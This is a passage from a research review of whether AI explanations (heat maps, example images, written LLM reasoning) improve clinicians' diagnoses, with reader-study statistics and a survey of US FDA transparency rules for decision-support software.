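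Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, applied the method to foundation models, large networks that developers adapt to many medical tasks. Using only 10 features per image, they recovered up to 87.8% of the performance that the full list of numbers gave on later tasks. An auditor could read through 10 features and might find one that responds to a scanner or a ruler, even without suspecting either beforehand. But 87.8% is the best result, and the 10 features could leave out a shortcut. The features' names are also post-hoc explanations, and a language model may name a feature "fluid in the lung" when the feature responds to the drain that doctors insert to remove the fluid.

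Auditors can test the name given to a feature by switching that feature off and checking whether the diagnosis changes, much as the COVID-19 auditors swapped markers. A stricter test would be to plant a shortcut, such as Adebayo and colleagues' blur, and ask people who don't know about it to find it among the features.

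## Do heat maps, examples and feature lists improve clinicians' diagnoses?

A clinician sees an explanation while deciding whether to accept the model's answer for a patient. Supporters of explainable AI expect explanations to make clinicians more willing to follow good advice and quicker to notice bad advice. Reader studies can test both expectations, but many omit a comparison needed to do so.

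### What a study has to compare

The test of Prescience could not separate the effect of its explanations from that of its risk estimates. To separate them, researchers need three conditions: no AI, the AI's answer alone, and the AI's answer with an explanation. The effect of the explanation is the difference between the results of the last two.

The cases must also include some that the AI gets wrong. These invented figures show the share of correct diagnoses in a study where the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases:

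| Cases | No AI | AI answer alone | AI answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right (80) | 75% | 88% | 92% |
| AI is wrong (20) | 50% | 38% | 27% |
| All (100) | 70% | 78% | 79% |

A study that compared only "no AI" with "AI answer with explanation" would report a gain of 9 points, although 8 of them came from the answer. The explanation added the other point, but it made clinicians follow the AI more often even when it was wrong, which is harmful. At a hospital where the AI is right in only 60 of 100 cases, the same behaviour would give 68% correct diagnoses with the answer alone and 66% with the explanation.

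The order of the conditions matters too. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians’ Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, had 28 clinicians diagnose ten breast images without AI and then ten at each of four levels of support. The AI gave only a label at first, then added probabilities, then the tumour's location, and finally its confidence in that location. According to Ud Din and colleagues, clinicians were less accurate with the more detailed explanations than with the label alone. But everyone went through the levels in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed. Random assignment avoids this problem, as well as the effect of practice, which could make the last condition in other studies look better than it is.

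Researchers can also test explanations by showing clinicians meaningless ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test for a model that recommends insulin doses and lists how much each feature contributed. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the contributions among the features without telling the physicians. If physicians respond to a shuffled list as they do to a real one, they are persuaded by the presence of an explanation, regardless of its content.

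### Explaining a deliberately biased model

In a randomized study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help clinicians recognise a faulty model. 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, reviewed their laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

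Each participant was to see two cases without AI and six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a standard model, and the other three with predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 231 participants to see only the predictions and 226 to also see the regions of the X-ray that had most affected the predictions.

The biased models' explanations did reveal the fault by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. By contrast, in an example from Michigan Engineering, the standard model's explanation for a patient with pneumonia highlights clinically relevant areas of the lung.

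Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed their accuracy as follows:

| Model | Answer alone | Answer with highlighted regions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the accuracy clinicians lost when using the biased models (the researchers' figure before rounding), and that gain could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A modest benefit is possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than without AI. With the standard model, explanations added 1.5 points, and the intervals for the two gains overlap widely.

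One likely reason is that a heat map shows only location. To recognise the bias, clinicians who saw coloured bones had to work out that the model was responding to bone density and using it as a sign of age. They also had only three biased predictions from which to notice a pattern. The study used written cases, whereas clinicians at a bedside could have examined the patient or ordered another test. Its result is still strong evidence against relying on heat maps as a safeguard, because the bias was large and the maps did highlight it.

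### Highlighted regions and example films

In a 2024 paper in *Radiology*, Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared explanations that highlight regions of an X-ray with explanations that show example films. They recruited 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice that a panel of radiologists had prepared but that the researchers presented as coming from an AI tool called "ChestAId". The advice was wrong in two of the eight cases.

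Half of the design depended on chance assignment between two kinds of explanation. Some physicians saw boxes around the important regions of the film. Others saw a typical film of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. Their accuracy was:

| Advice | With boxes | With an example film |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes clearly worked better when the advice was correct. The difference for wrong advice could be due to chance, and the researchers say that two such cases per physician may have been too few to detect an effect. Across the study's mix of six cases with correct advice and two with wrong advice, physicians with boxes had an overall accuracy about 5 percentage points higher.

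The researchers also measured what they call simple trust, or reliance without verification, by how quickly a physician accepted or departed from the advice. Physicians who saw the boxes tended to accept advice after less consideration, even when it was wrong. They didn't rate the advice as significantly more useful, so the boxes seem to have influenced them without their noticing. Paul Yi, one of the study's senior researchers, warned that relying too much on the computer is a problem because AI is not always right, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

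Prinster and colleagues had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, and they did not report how accurate the physicians were unaided, so the study can't show whether either explanation was better than none. Radiologists drew the boxes, and none of the explanations came from a model. On a correct case, a box therefore marked where an expert had seen the disease, which a real heat map may not do.

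*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* included advice both with and without marks on the film. According to Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, physicians who were not experts in the task could benefit from the marks, but experts did not improve significantly. All the advice was correct, so the experiment could detect the benefit of following it but not the harm from following advice too readily.

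An explanation can help clinicians spot bad advice only if they examine it. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* tested this with intensive-care doctors, who assessed six simulated patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. Ud Din and colleagues report that the doctors paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's recommendation was unsafe than when it was safe. These were treatment decisions, but a radiologist who only glances at a heat map would have the same difficulty spotting bad advice.

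### Melanoma explanations in dermatologists' terms

A group in Heidelberg led by Titus Brinker built a system that explains its diagnoses in terms closer to those dermatologists use. It names the features that suggest melanoma or a harmless mole and marks them on the image. Tirtha Chanda and colleagues tested it in 2024 with 116 clinicians, who worked without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then with the explanation as well. The explanation increased the clinicians' confidence and their trust in the system, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy compared with the diagnosis alone.

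The group's later eye-tracking study found a small benefit. Across 16 images, 76 dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with a system that explained its diagnoses than with one that didn't. They also looked at more points in the image when they disagreed with the system or when a lesion was difficult, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort. A gain of this size could matter in screening, but a study with ten participants would probably be too small to detect it.

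### Ten clinicians estimate the age of a foetus

Nicolson and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran the three-way comparison with a model whose explanation is part of its calculation. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated a foetus's age from an ultrasound image of its head. Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the age on a growth chart. In the study, the participants had to judge by eye, which none of them had trained to do.

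The model was a prototype network that placed each foetus in an age range, usually about two weeks wide. The researchers simplified it so that four comparisons with stored images accounted for an average of 80% of its calculation. They showed the clinicians these comparisons with heat maps and the message "this looks like that".

Each clinician judged 65 images, covering ages from 13 to 42 weeks, at three stages at least a day apart:

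| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Image only | 23.5 days |
| Image and the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| Image, estimate and explanation | 14.3 days |

The estimate clearly helped (p = 0.008), but the further gain of 1.4 days with explanations was not significant (p = 0.6). Nicolson and colleagues calculated these p-values as if different people had taken part in each stage. Comparing each clinician's own results between stages makes better use of the data, and the ten published changes then give a 95% confidence interval from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The study therefore doesn't establish whether explanations helped on average. Practice could also explain part of any gain, since explanations always came last.

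The average conceals large differences between people. Six clinicians became more accurate at the last stage, one of them by only 0.2 days, and four became less accurate. These four responded in very different ways:

| Change in average error | Agreement with the model, before and after explanations | The clinician's view of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| −7.1 days | 49% to 98% | They increased trust and understanding |
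| −7.1 days | 29% to 37% | They showed where to look but were sometimes "completely off" |
| +0.4 days | 100% to 100% | Proof that the algorithm is accurate would be enough |
| +4.4 days | 97% to 69% | They caused a loss of interest in the algorithm, so the clinician stopped revealing its predictions |

The model's average error was 9.4 days, lower than the clinicians' average at any stage, so clinicians were likely to do better the more often they copied it. The results of the clinicians in the first and last rows fit this explanation. The clinician in the second row improved just as much while still disagreeing with the model on most images, so copying can't fully explain the results.

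Clinicians who found the explanations more helpful tended to improve more (r = −0.74 between their ratings and the change in error). But they gave those ratings after the last stage. Nothing the researchers had asked beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not have used these data to decide which staff should see explanations.

The explanations also did not build trust. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, which could be due to chance, while the clinicians' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly. Several participants found the comparisons confusing, and one complained that the boxes sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the front. The explanations described the model's calculation in terms that these clinicians did not use.

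### Measuring appropriate reliance

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a clinician follows the AI at the right times. Nicolson and colleagues first measured how far the model's estimate moved her:

weight of advice = (first estimate − revised estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Suppose she first estimates 190 days, the model says 205, and she changes her estimate to 200. The weight of advice is 10/15, or 0.67. A weight of 0 means she ignored the model, and 1 means she adopted its estimate. The average was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, which is not a significant difference.

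The researchers then asked whether each move was justified. They counted a clinician as relying on the model if her revised estimate was closer to the model's than her first one had been. Relying was the right choice if the model's estimate was closer to the true age than her first estimate:

| | Model was more accurate than her first estimate | Model was not more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| She moved towards the model | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
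| She did not move towards it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

If the true age is 210 days, her move from 190 to 200 is appropriate, because the model's estimate of 205 was closer than her own. If her first estimate had been 208 and the model's 190, a move to 200 would be over-reliance. This definition avoids setting an arbitrary limit on how close an estimate must be to count as correct.

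Clinicians relied on the model appropriately in 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant change. With explanations, they under-relied on the model, ignoring its estimate when it was better than their own, about twice as often as they over-relied on it, following its estimate when it was worse. Over-reliance may be the more common error where the clinicians are experts and the model is weaker.

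The measure also has weaknesses. If the model is better on 75% of the images, a clinician who always moves towards its estimate scores 75% without using any judgement. A clinician whose first estimate is within a day of a slightly better one from the model counts as under-relying if she doesn't change hers. Researchers therefore need to report the score alongside the clinicians' and the model's accuracy, and how often each was right when they disagreed.

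### Why the reviews disagree

The largest recent review, by Ud Din and colleagues, seems to contradict these findings. Of its 34 studies that directly measured clinical decisions, 23 reported that explainable AI improved them, 6 had mixed results, 4 found no effect and 1 found harm. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Of 13 studies that tested how explanations affected clinicians' performance, 5 found an improvement, 6 found no effect, and 2 found that clinicians did worse than with unexplained AI.

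Much of the difference probably comes from the baseline. Ud Din and colleagues accept studies that compare explained AI with either unexplained AI or no AI. One of the successes they cite is a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Later in the same review, they report that accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's answer alone and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The heat map added only 0.8 points, which was not significant, and 31% of the changes that clinicians made in response to it were wrong. By the same standard, the Oxford study could count as a success for explained AI because error fell by 9.2 days, although 7.8 of those days came with the estimate alone.

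Study size also matters. Jackson and colleagues included only studies with at least 30 clinicians, while the median in Ud Din and colleagues' review was 10. In a group that small, one or two people with strong responses can determine the result, and researchers may be less likely to publish a small study that finds no effect. Ud Din and colleagues rate about 60% of their studies as having a high risk of bias. Jackson and colleagues' review, unlike Ud Din and colleagues', was not limited to images, so comparing the two reviews' counts is not a direct test of study quality.

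Ud Din and colleagues found only six studies that directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong AI advice. Two reported a benefit, two reported harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the studies that reported harm, ten clinicians followed deliberately wrong predictions 86% of the time, whatever the format, including lists of SHAP values. Ud Din and colleagues excluded a larger experiment from their main count because its explanations were designed by hand. In that experiment, which collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists, neither heat maps nor heat maps with numerical attributes reduced reliance on wrong suggestions.

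Clinicians' opinions are a poor substitute for such tests. Ud Din and colleagues report that 24 of 33 studies found greater trust or confidence, and 20 of 22 found that clinicians considered the explanations useful. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians and medical students, 88% of whom agreed that AI should explain its diagnosis. They preferred a box combined with a written report, but even with that format, 32% of their diagnoses were false and another 20% partly false. Error rates in practice should not be expected to match these, because the researchers had made half of the AI's diagnoses wrong, but the results show that the most popular format gave limited protection against the AI's mistakes.

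Ud Din and colleagues consider examples more promising than heat maps. The two studies that found better protection against wrong advice both used this approach. In one, 16 readers saw similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, 10 clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis. In both, clinicians compared possibilities themselves instead of just seeing an example attached to a verdict, which may be why the explanations helped. The largest study of examples in the review compared counterfactual images with two kinds of heat map, and its 118 participants understood and trusted the counterfactuals more. They were not medical experts, so the result is weak evidence about clinicians' diagnoses. Prinster and colleagues found that showing physicians a typical film in support of a verdict worked less well than showing them boxes.

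Evidence from real clinics is even scarcer. In one emergency department, 45 physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. A study at three centres, however, reported a significant improvement. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians long enough to show whether they get better at using explanations or stop looking at them.

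## Do written explanations improve diagnoses?

Written explanations may help readers check a model's advice, or they may only make wrong advice more convincing. Two large experiments published in 2026 compared written explanations with unexplained advice, and their results seem to conflict. Radiologists did best with written explanations in one experiment, but in the other, primary care physicians gained least from them, and lay people who read them were misled more often.

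### Radiologists with step-by-step reasons

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each from the Image Challenge of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A case consisted of a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, which had received the same text and images:

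| Output | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – | – |
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 30 | 65% (first diagnosis), 80% (any of the five) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

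Radiologists who saw a model's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the model's errors.

The plain diagnosis averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step version, and its published example goes through the scan findings before naming a cancer. So at least in some cases, the experiment compared a short explanation with a long one. The step-by-step example gives the diagnosis before the reasons, so the reasons can't have influenced it.

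### Where the 7-point gap came from

GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when the researchers asked for steps and in 15 when they did not. A difference of one case could easily be due to chance, but it gave one group of radiologists better advice. Its effect shows up when their accuracy is split in two:

accuracy = (share of advice that is right × how often they follow it) + (share of advice that is wrong × how often they are right anyway)

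The published rates imply that radiologists followed correct advice 92.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasons and 88.9% of the time when it was a plain diagnosis. The advice was correct in 80% of cases with reasons and 75% without, so radiologists followed correct advice in 0.80 × 92.4% = 73.9% of all cases in the first group and 0.75 × 88.9% = 66.7% in the second. This 7.2-point difference accounts for the whole gap between the groups. More than half of it comes from the one extra case in which the advice with reasons was correct, and the rest from radiologists following correct advice more often.

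Radiologists repeated a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasons and about 28% of the time when it came without them, so the reasons did not appear to help them catch errors. They followed a correct diagnosis slightly more often when its reasons were faulty (94.0%) than when they were sound (90.8%). The cases with faulty reasons were different from those with sound ones, so this comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that radiologists were checking the reasons closely.

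The step-by-step format looks safer than the list of five diagnoses. In the seven cases where the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists still chose it 63% of the time if its justification was sound and 80% if it was not. The correct diagnosis was second on the list in three of those cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can seem complete and discourage physicians from considering others.

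The researchers tried several ways to account for differences in GPT-4's accuracy. In a regression that adjusted for whether its diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasons still raised the odds of a correct answer by about 66% over a plain diagnosis (p = 0.016). This is their best evidence that the reasons themselves helped. They also looked only at cases where the three formats were equally right or equally wrong, which seems to have left just eight. Accuracy in those cases was 89.6% with a plain diagnosis, 94.0% with steps and 95.8% with the list. The steps had no significant effect, but scores that high left little room for improvement.

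It is unclear whether the gap remains after adjusting for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics. The paper reports an adjusted gap of 7.0 points between step-by-step reasons and a plain diagnosis, which is no longer significant (p = 0.081). But it reports the same numbers for the comparison between a plain diagnosis and no AI. If they belong to that comparison, the adjusted gap is 8.1 points, because step-by-step reasons gained 15.1 points over no AI.

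### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both the public and physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who had called explanations for individual patients a false hope, was one of the senior researchers. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* and DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) report the same main results from the journal version. The finer details come from the preprint.

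In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether they showed melanoma or a harmless mole. An image classifier gave advice that was right for 10 of the 12. Participants saw its prediction and confidence, either alone or with one of three additions: a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same label, or reasons written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Without AI they were right 69.7% of the time. Their accuracy changed by the following number of points:

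| Assistance | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written reasons | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written reasons had the best average because the AI was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If p is the share of cases the AI gets right, these effects cancel when 4.8p = 6.5(1 − p), or p = 0.58. If people reacted to written reasons in the same way, the reasons would improve the average for any AI that is right more than 58% of the time, but they would also make each of its errors more harmful.

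An average also counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm equally. Most of the improvement with AI came from recognising harmless moles. In one of its errors, the AI labelled an unusual but benign mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the label by pointing out that the mole's two halves did not match. That description was reasonable, since such moles can be asymmetrical. A dermatologist would know this, but a lay person probably would not.

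Lay participants had trouble telling good explanations from bad ones. When the AI was right, written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor helped participants more than poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images did. When the AI was wrong, written explanations weakened the link between participants' confidence and their accuracy.

Advice without an explanation also has a large effect when people know little about the task. In a trial described by Lutton (2026), members of the public correctly named skin conditions from photographs 22.8% of the time with an AI tool and 7.9% of the time with ordinary searches. The tool did not improve their understanding of what to do next.

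### Were the physicians resilient?

In Xu and colleagues' second experiment, 153 primary care physicians gave up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin diseases. Their first choice was correct 11.5% of the time without AI. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points when they saw only the AI's prediction and by 17.7 points when they also saw written reasons, the smallest gain among the four AI conditions. The 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.268), so the study does not show that adding written reasons made physicians less accurate.

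Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, regardless of the explanation. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise. Xu says in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion.

But physicians whose unaided diagnoses are right only 11.5% of the time cannot become much less accurate. The AI was wrong on about 2.5 of each physician's 12 images, or about 380 judgements in all. If unaided accuracy was the same on those images, only about 44 of these judgements would have been correct before assistance, or 11 for each kind of assistance. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have been misled, but her accuracy would not change. Measuring reliance here requires counting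 how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answer.

Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, meaning those who never gave a correct answer when the AI was wrong. This measure has the same weakness. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each image would have a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of missing two images that the AI got wrong, and so of being counted as deferential. This weakness could also partly explain why deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice.

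The researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. This supports their view that expertise protects physicians, because a floor effect would limit the students' losses too. Still, if the students were less accurate than the physicians, they would be counted as deferring to the AI more often even if they ignored its advice.

When clinicians start from high accuracy, experience only partly protects them from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Xu and colleagues' physicians may be more resilient, but their experiment had little chance of detecting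 a lack of resilience.

### Reaching a diagnosis or defending one

In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 made the diagnosis itself, so asking it for step-by-step reasoning could change its diagnosis. In the dermatology experiment, a separate classifier made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V then had to explain it. When the classifier was wrong, GPT-4V had to justify a wrong answer, so its explanation could make the advice more persuasive but not more accurate.

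The participants and cases also differed. The radiologists worked in their own field and had a short history of each patient. The primary care physicians had only a photograph, and many of them see few of the rarer skin diseases. In the dermatology experiment, even the simplest form of advice included the classifier's confidence, which may have given physicians more information about its reliability than a written explanation did.

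Chance alone could explain the conflict. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of written reasons, compared with simpler advice, runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points in the radiology experiment and from −20.7 to 4.4 points among the primary care physicians. Both intervals include a small benefit of 1 to 4 points. Neither experiment tested whether the written reasons were faithful.

### Clinicians preferred text to heat maps

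An earlier experiment found that people with medical training relied too much on written reasons. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students, who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, to judge 80 X-rays each. The AI suggested one finding per X-ray, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with a sentence or two of text, and 20 with both, in random order. A smaller model trained on radiologists' reports wrote the text, again to fit a finding already chosen.

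Participants liked the text best and the heat maps least. They estimated that the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both gave equally accurate advice. The explanations made no significant difference to participants' average accuracy across all films. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with heat maps alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both.

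Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. An explanation can be largely correct even when the diagnosis is wrong, for instance if it accurately describes a shadow but attributes it to the wrong disease. Such explanations were the most dangerous, making participants 10.1% more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion than if they had seen no explanation. Fact-checking the text would not have protected them, just as it would not have revealed DeepRare's error about the patient with bone disease.

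Combining text with a heat map worked better. When explanations were sound for right suggestions and poor for wrong ones, participants who saw both text and map were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw no explanation. A clinician can compare the two and may become suspicious if the text describes the base of the lung while the map colours the shoulder. This fits the small benefit in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the eye-tracking study from Heidelberg, whose system named and marked the features of a mole. However, Kayser and colleagues found that combined explanations also misled people when the quality of the explanation did not match that of the advice. A hospital can't show only the helpful explanations, because it would first have to know which diagnoses were right.

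### Who should answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Some made a diagnosis, then saw the advice and could revise their answer. Others saw the advice from the start, then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders for either the public or the physicians.

The researchers nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, because more participants were deferential when the advice came first. Among physicians given written explanations, the deferential share rose by 19 percentage points, the largest increase for any kind of assistance. The recommendation is a sensible precaution, but it relies on a measure that does not distinguish deference from low accuracy.

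Other evidence doesn't settle whether physicians should see advice before or after forming their own hypothesis. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or the second opinion. Early advice may help a physician who would not have thought of the disease, while late advice lets her compare it with a judgement she has already made on her own.

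### A newer model that cites its sources

These experiments with written explanations used GPT-4 or older models. Newer models make fewer errors, which should raise the average benefit of following their advice, but clinicians may become less alert to the errors that remain. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) found that its model's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. The researchers inferred that showing physicians the model's reasoning would probably not improve their diagnoses, but they did not test this directly.

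In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with a newer model, Meta's Llama-4 Scout. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to the sources it finds. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could change their own answers. They also rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct.

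The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Every physician saw the sources, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the sources and how much from the AI's answer.

The sources did carry useful information. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found at least one supporting source, and 65.8% otherwise. Physicians therefore had good reason to give more weight to answers with apparent support, but they did so for wrong answers too:

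| Situation | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The second row covers only 48 decisions, and the support was not randomly assigned. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, despite the instruction to judge them separately. Even so, a difference this large suggests that physicians can abandon a correct judgement when a source appears relevant. Recording their own answers before seeing CORA's, as all the physicians did, was not enough to prevent this.

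## What regulators require and what marketed tools disclose

Regulators use the word "transparency" both for documenting a model and for explaining its individual outputs. For the chest X-ray that scored 0.87, documentation would describe the patients whose films the developers used to train the model, the model's accuracy in tests and where it tends to fail. The physician would get the same document for every patient. An explanation would show her what in this man's film raised the score. US and EU rules mostly require documentation. Where they come closer to requiring an explanation, they let the developer choose its form and set no standard for how faithful it must be.

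### The US exemption for advice that clinicians can check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates software that helps to diagnose disease as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing her judgement. It must also let her independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

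The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. The conditions are law, but the FDA's interpretation is not binding.

Software that analyses medical images can't be exempt from FDA device regulation, however good its explanations are. The FDA counts X-rays, CT scans, pathology slides and skin photographs as medical images, along with pictures taken for other reasons if the software analyses them for a medical purpose. A prototype network that displayed every image comparison behind its answer would therefore still be a device. Software that works from a radiologist's written report instead of the scan can be exempt.

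The ban on signals also rules out software that analyses heart traces or gene sequences. A system like DeepRare might therefore qualify when it suggests diseases from symptoms alone, but not when it also analyses the patient's gene variants.

For independent review, the FDA mainly recommends documentation. Developers should identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built the algorithm, what data they used and how it performed in validation. The agency also wants the output to include information about the individual patient, such as missing or unexpected values. It says clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software's logic applied to that patient. Even developers of complex or proprietary software have to provide the basis for its recommendations.

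In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software reads a woman's medical record, including the written report of her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and disclosed its purpose, intended users and overall performance. The FDA would still regulate it as a device, because clinicians can't tell which inputs it considered, know too little about the data to judge whether the results apply to their patients, and have no information about the key variables that influenced the recommendation. That last objection is the closest the US rules come to requiring an explanation of a single output. A list of SHAP values might supply the missing information, but the guidance doesn't address whether such a list would be accurate or whether clinicians could use it.

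Software for urgent decisions also falls outside the exemption. Under earlier guidance, time-critical software automatically failed the condition about supporting a professional's decision. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 guidance drops most of that language, and the FDA now considers urgency when it judges whether a clinician can review the basis of the advice. The agency reasons that a clinician in a hurry can't check the advice properly and is more prone to automation bias. It does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours. A sepsis alarm is also a device, even if its model is a weighted sum that anyone could read.

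The exemption rests on the assumption that clinicians won't rely too much on advice if they can review its basis. The CORA experiment gives reason to doubt this, because its physicians often gave up correct answers when a source seemed to support CORA's wrong one. Software can therefore avoid FDA review by explaining its advice, even when the explanation doesn't protect clinicians from the software's errors.

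### The joint principles of 2024

For software that remains a device, the FDA has published nonbinding advice on transparency. In January 2024, FDA scientists wrote that few AI products came with an explanation of their algorithms that consumers could understand, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA defines 'transparency' for AI medical devices*. They recommended designing product information around the people who will use it.

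That June, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency issued joint principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. They describe transparency as clearly communicating a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, meaning how it reached a result. The words "when available" make explanation optional, and a developer can document the other three for any model, including one that nobody can interpret.

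### Documentation in health-record software

A separate federal rule covers predictive tools that companies supply with health-record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for this software. More than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to the National Law Review.

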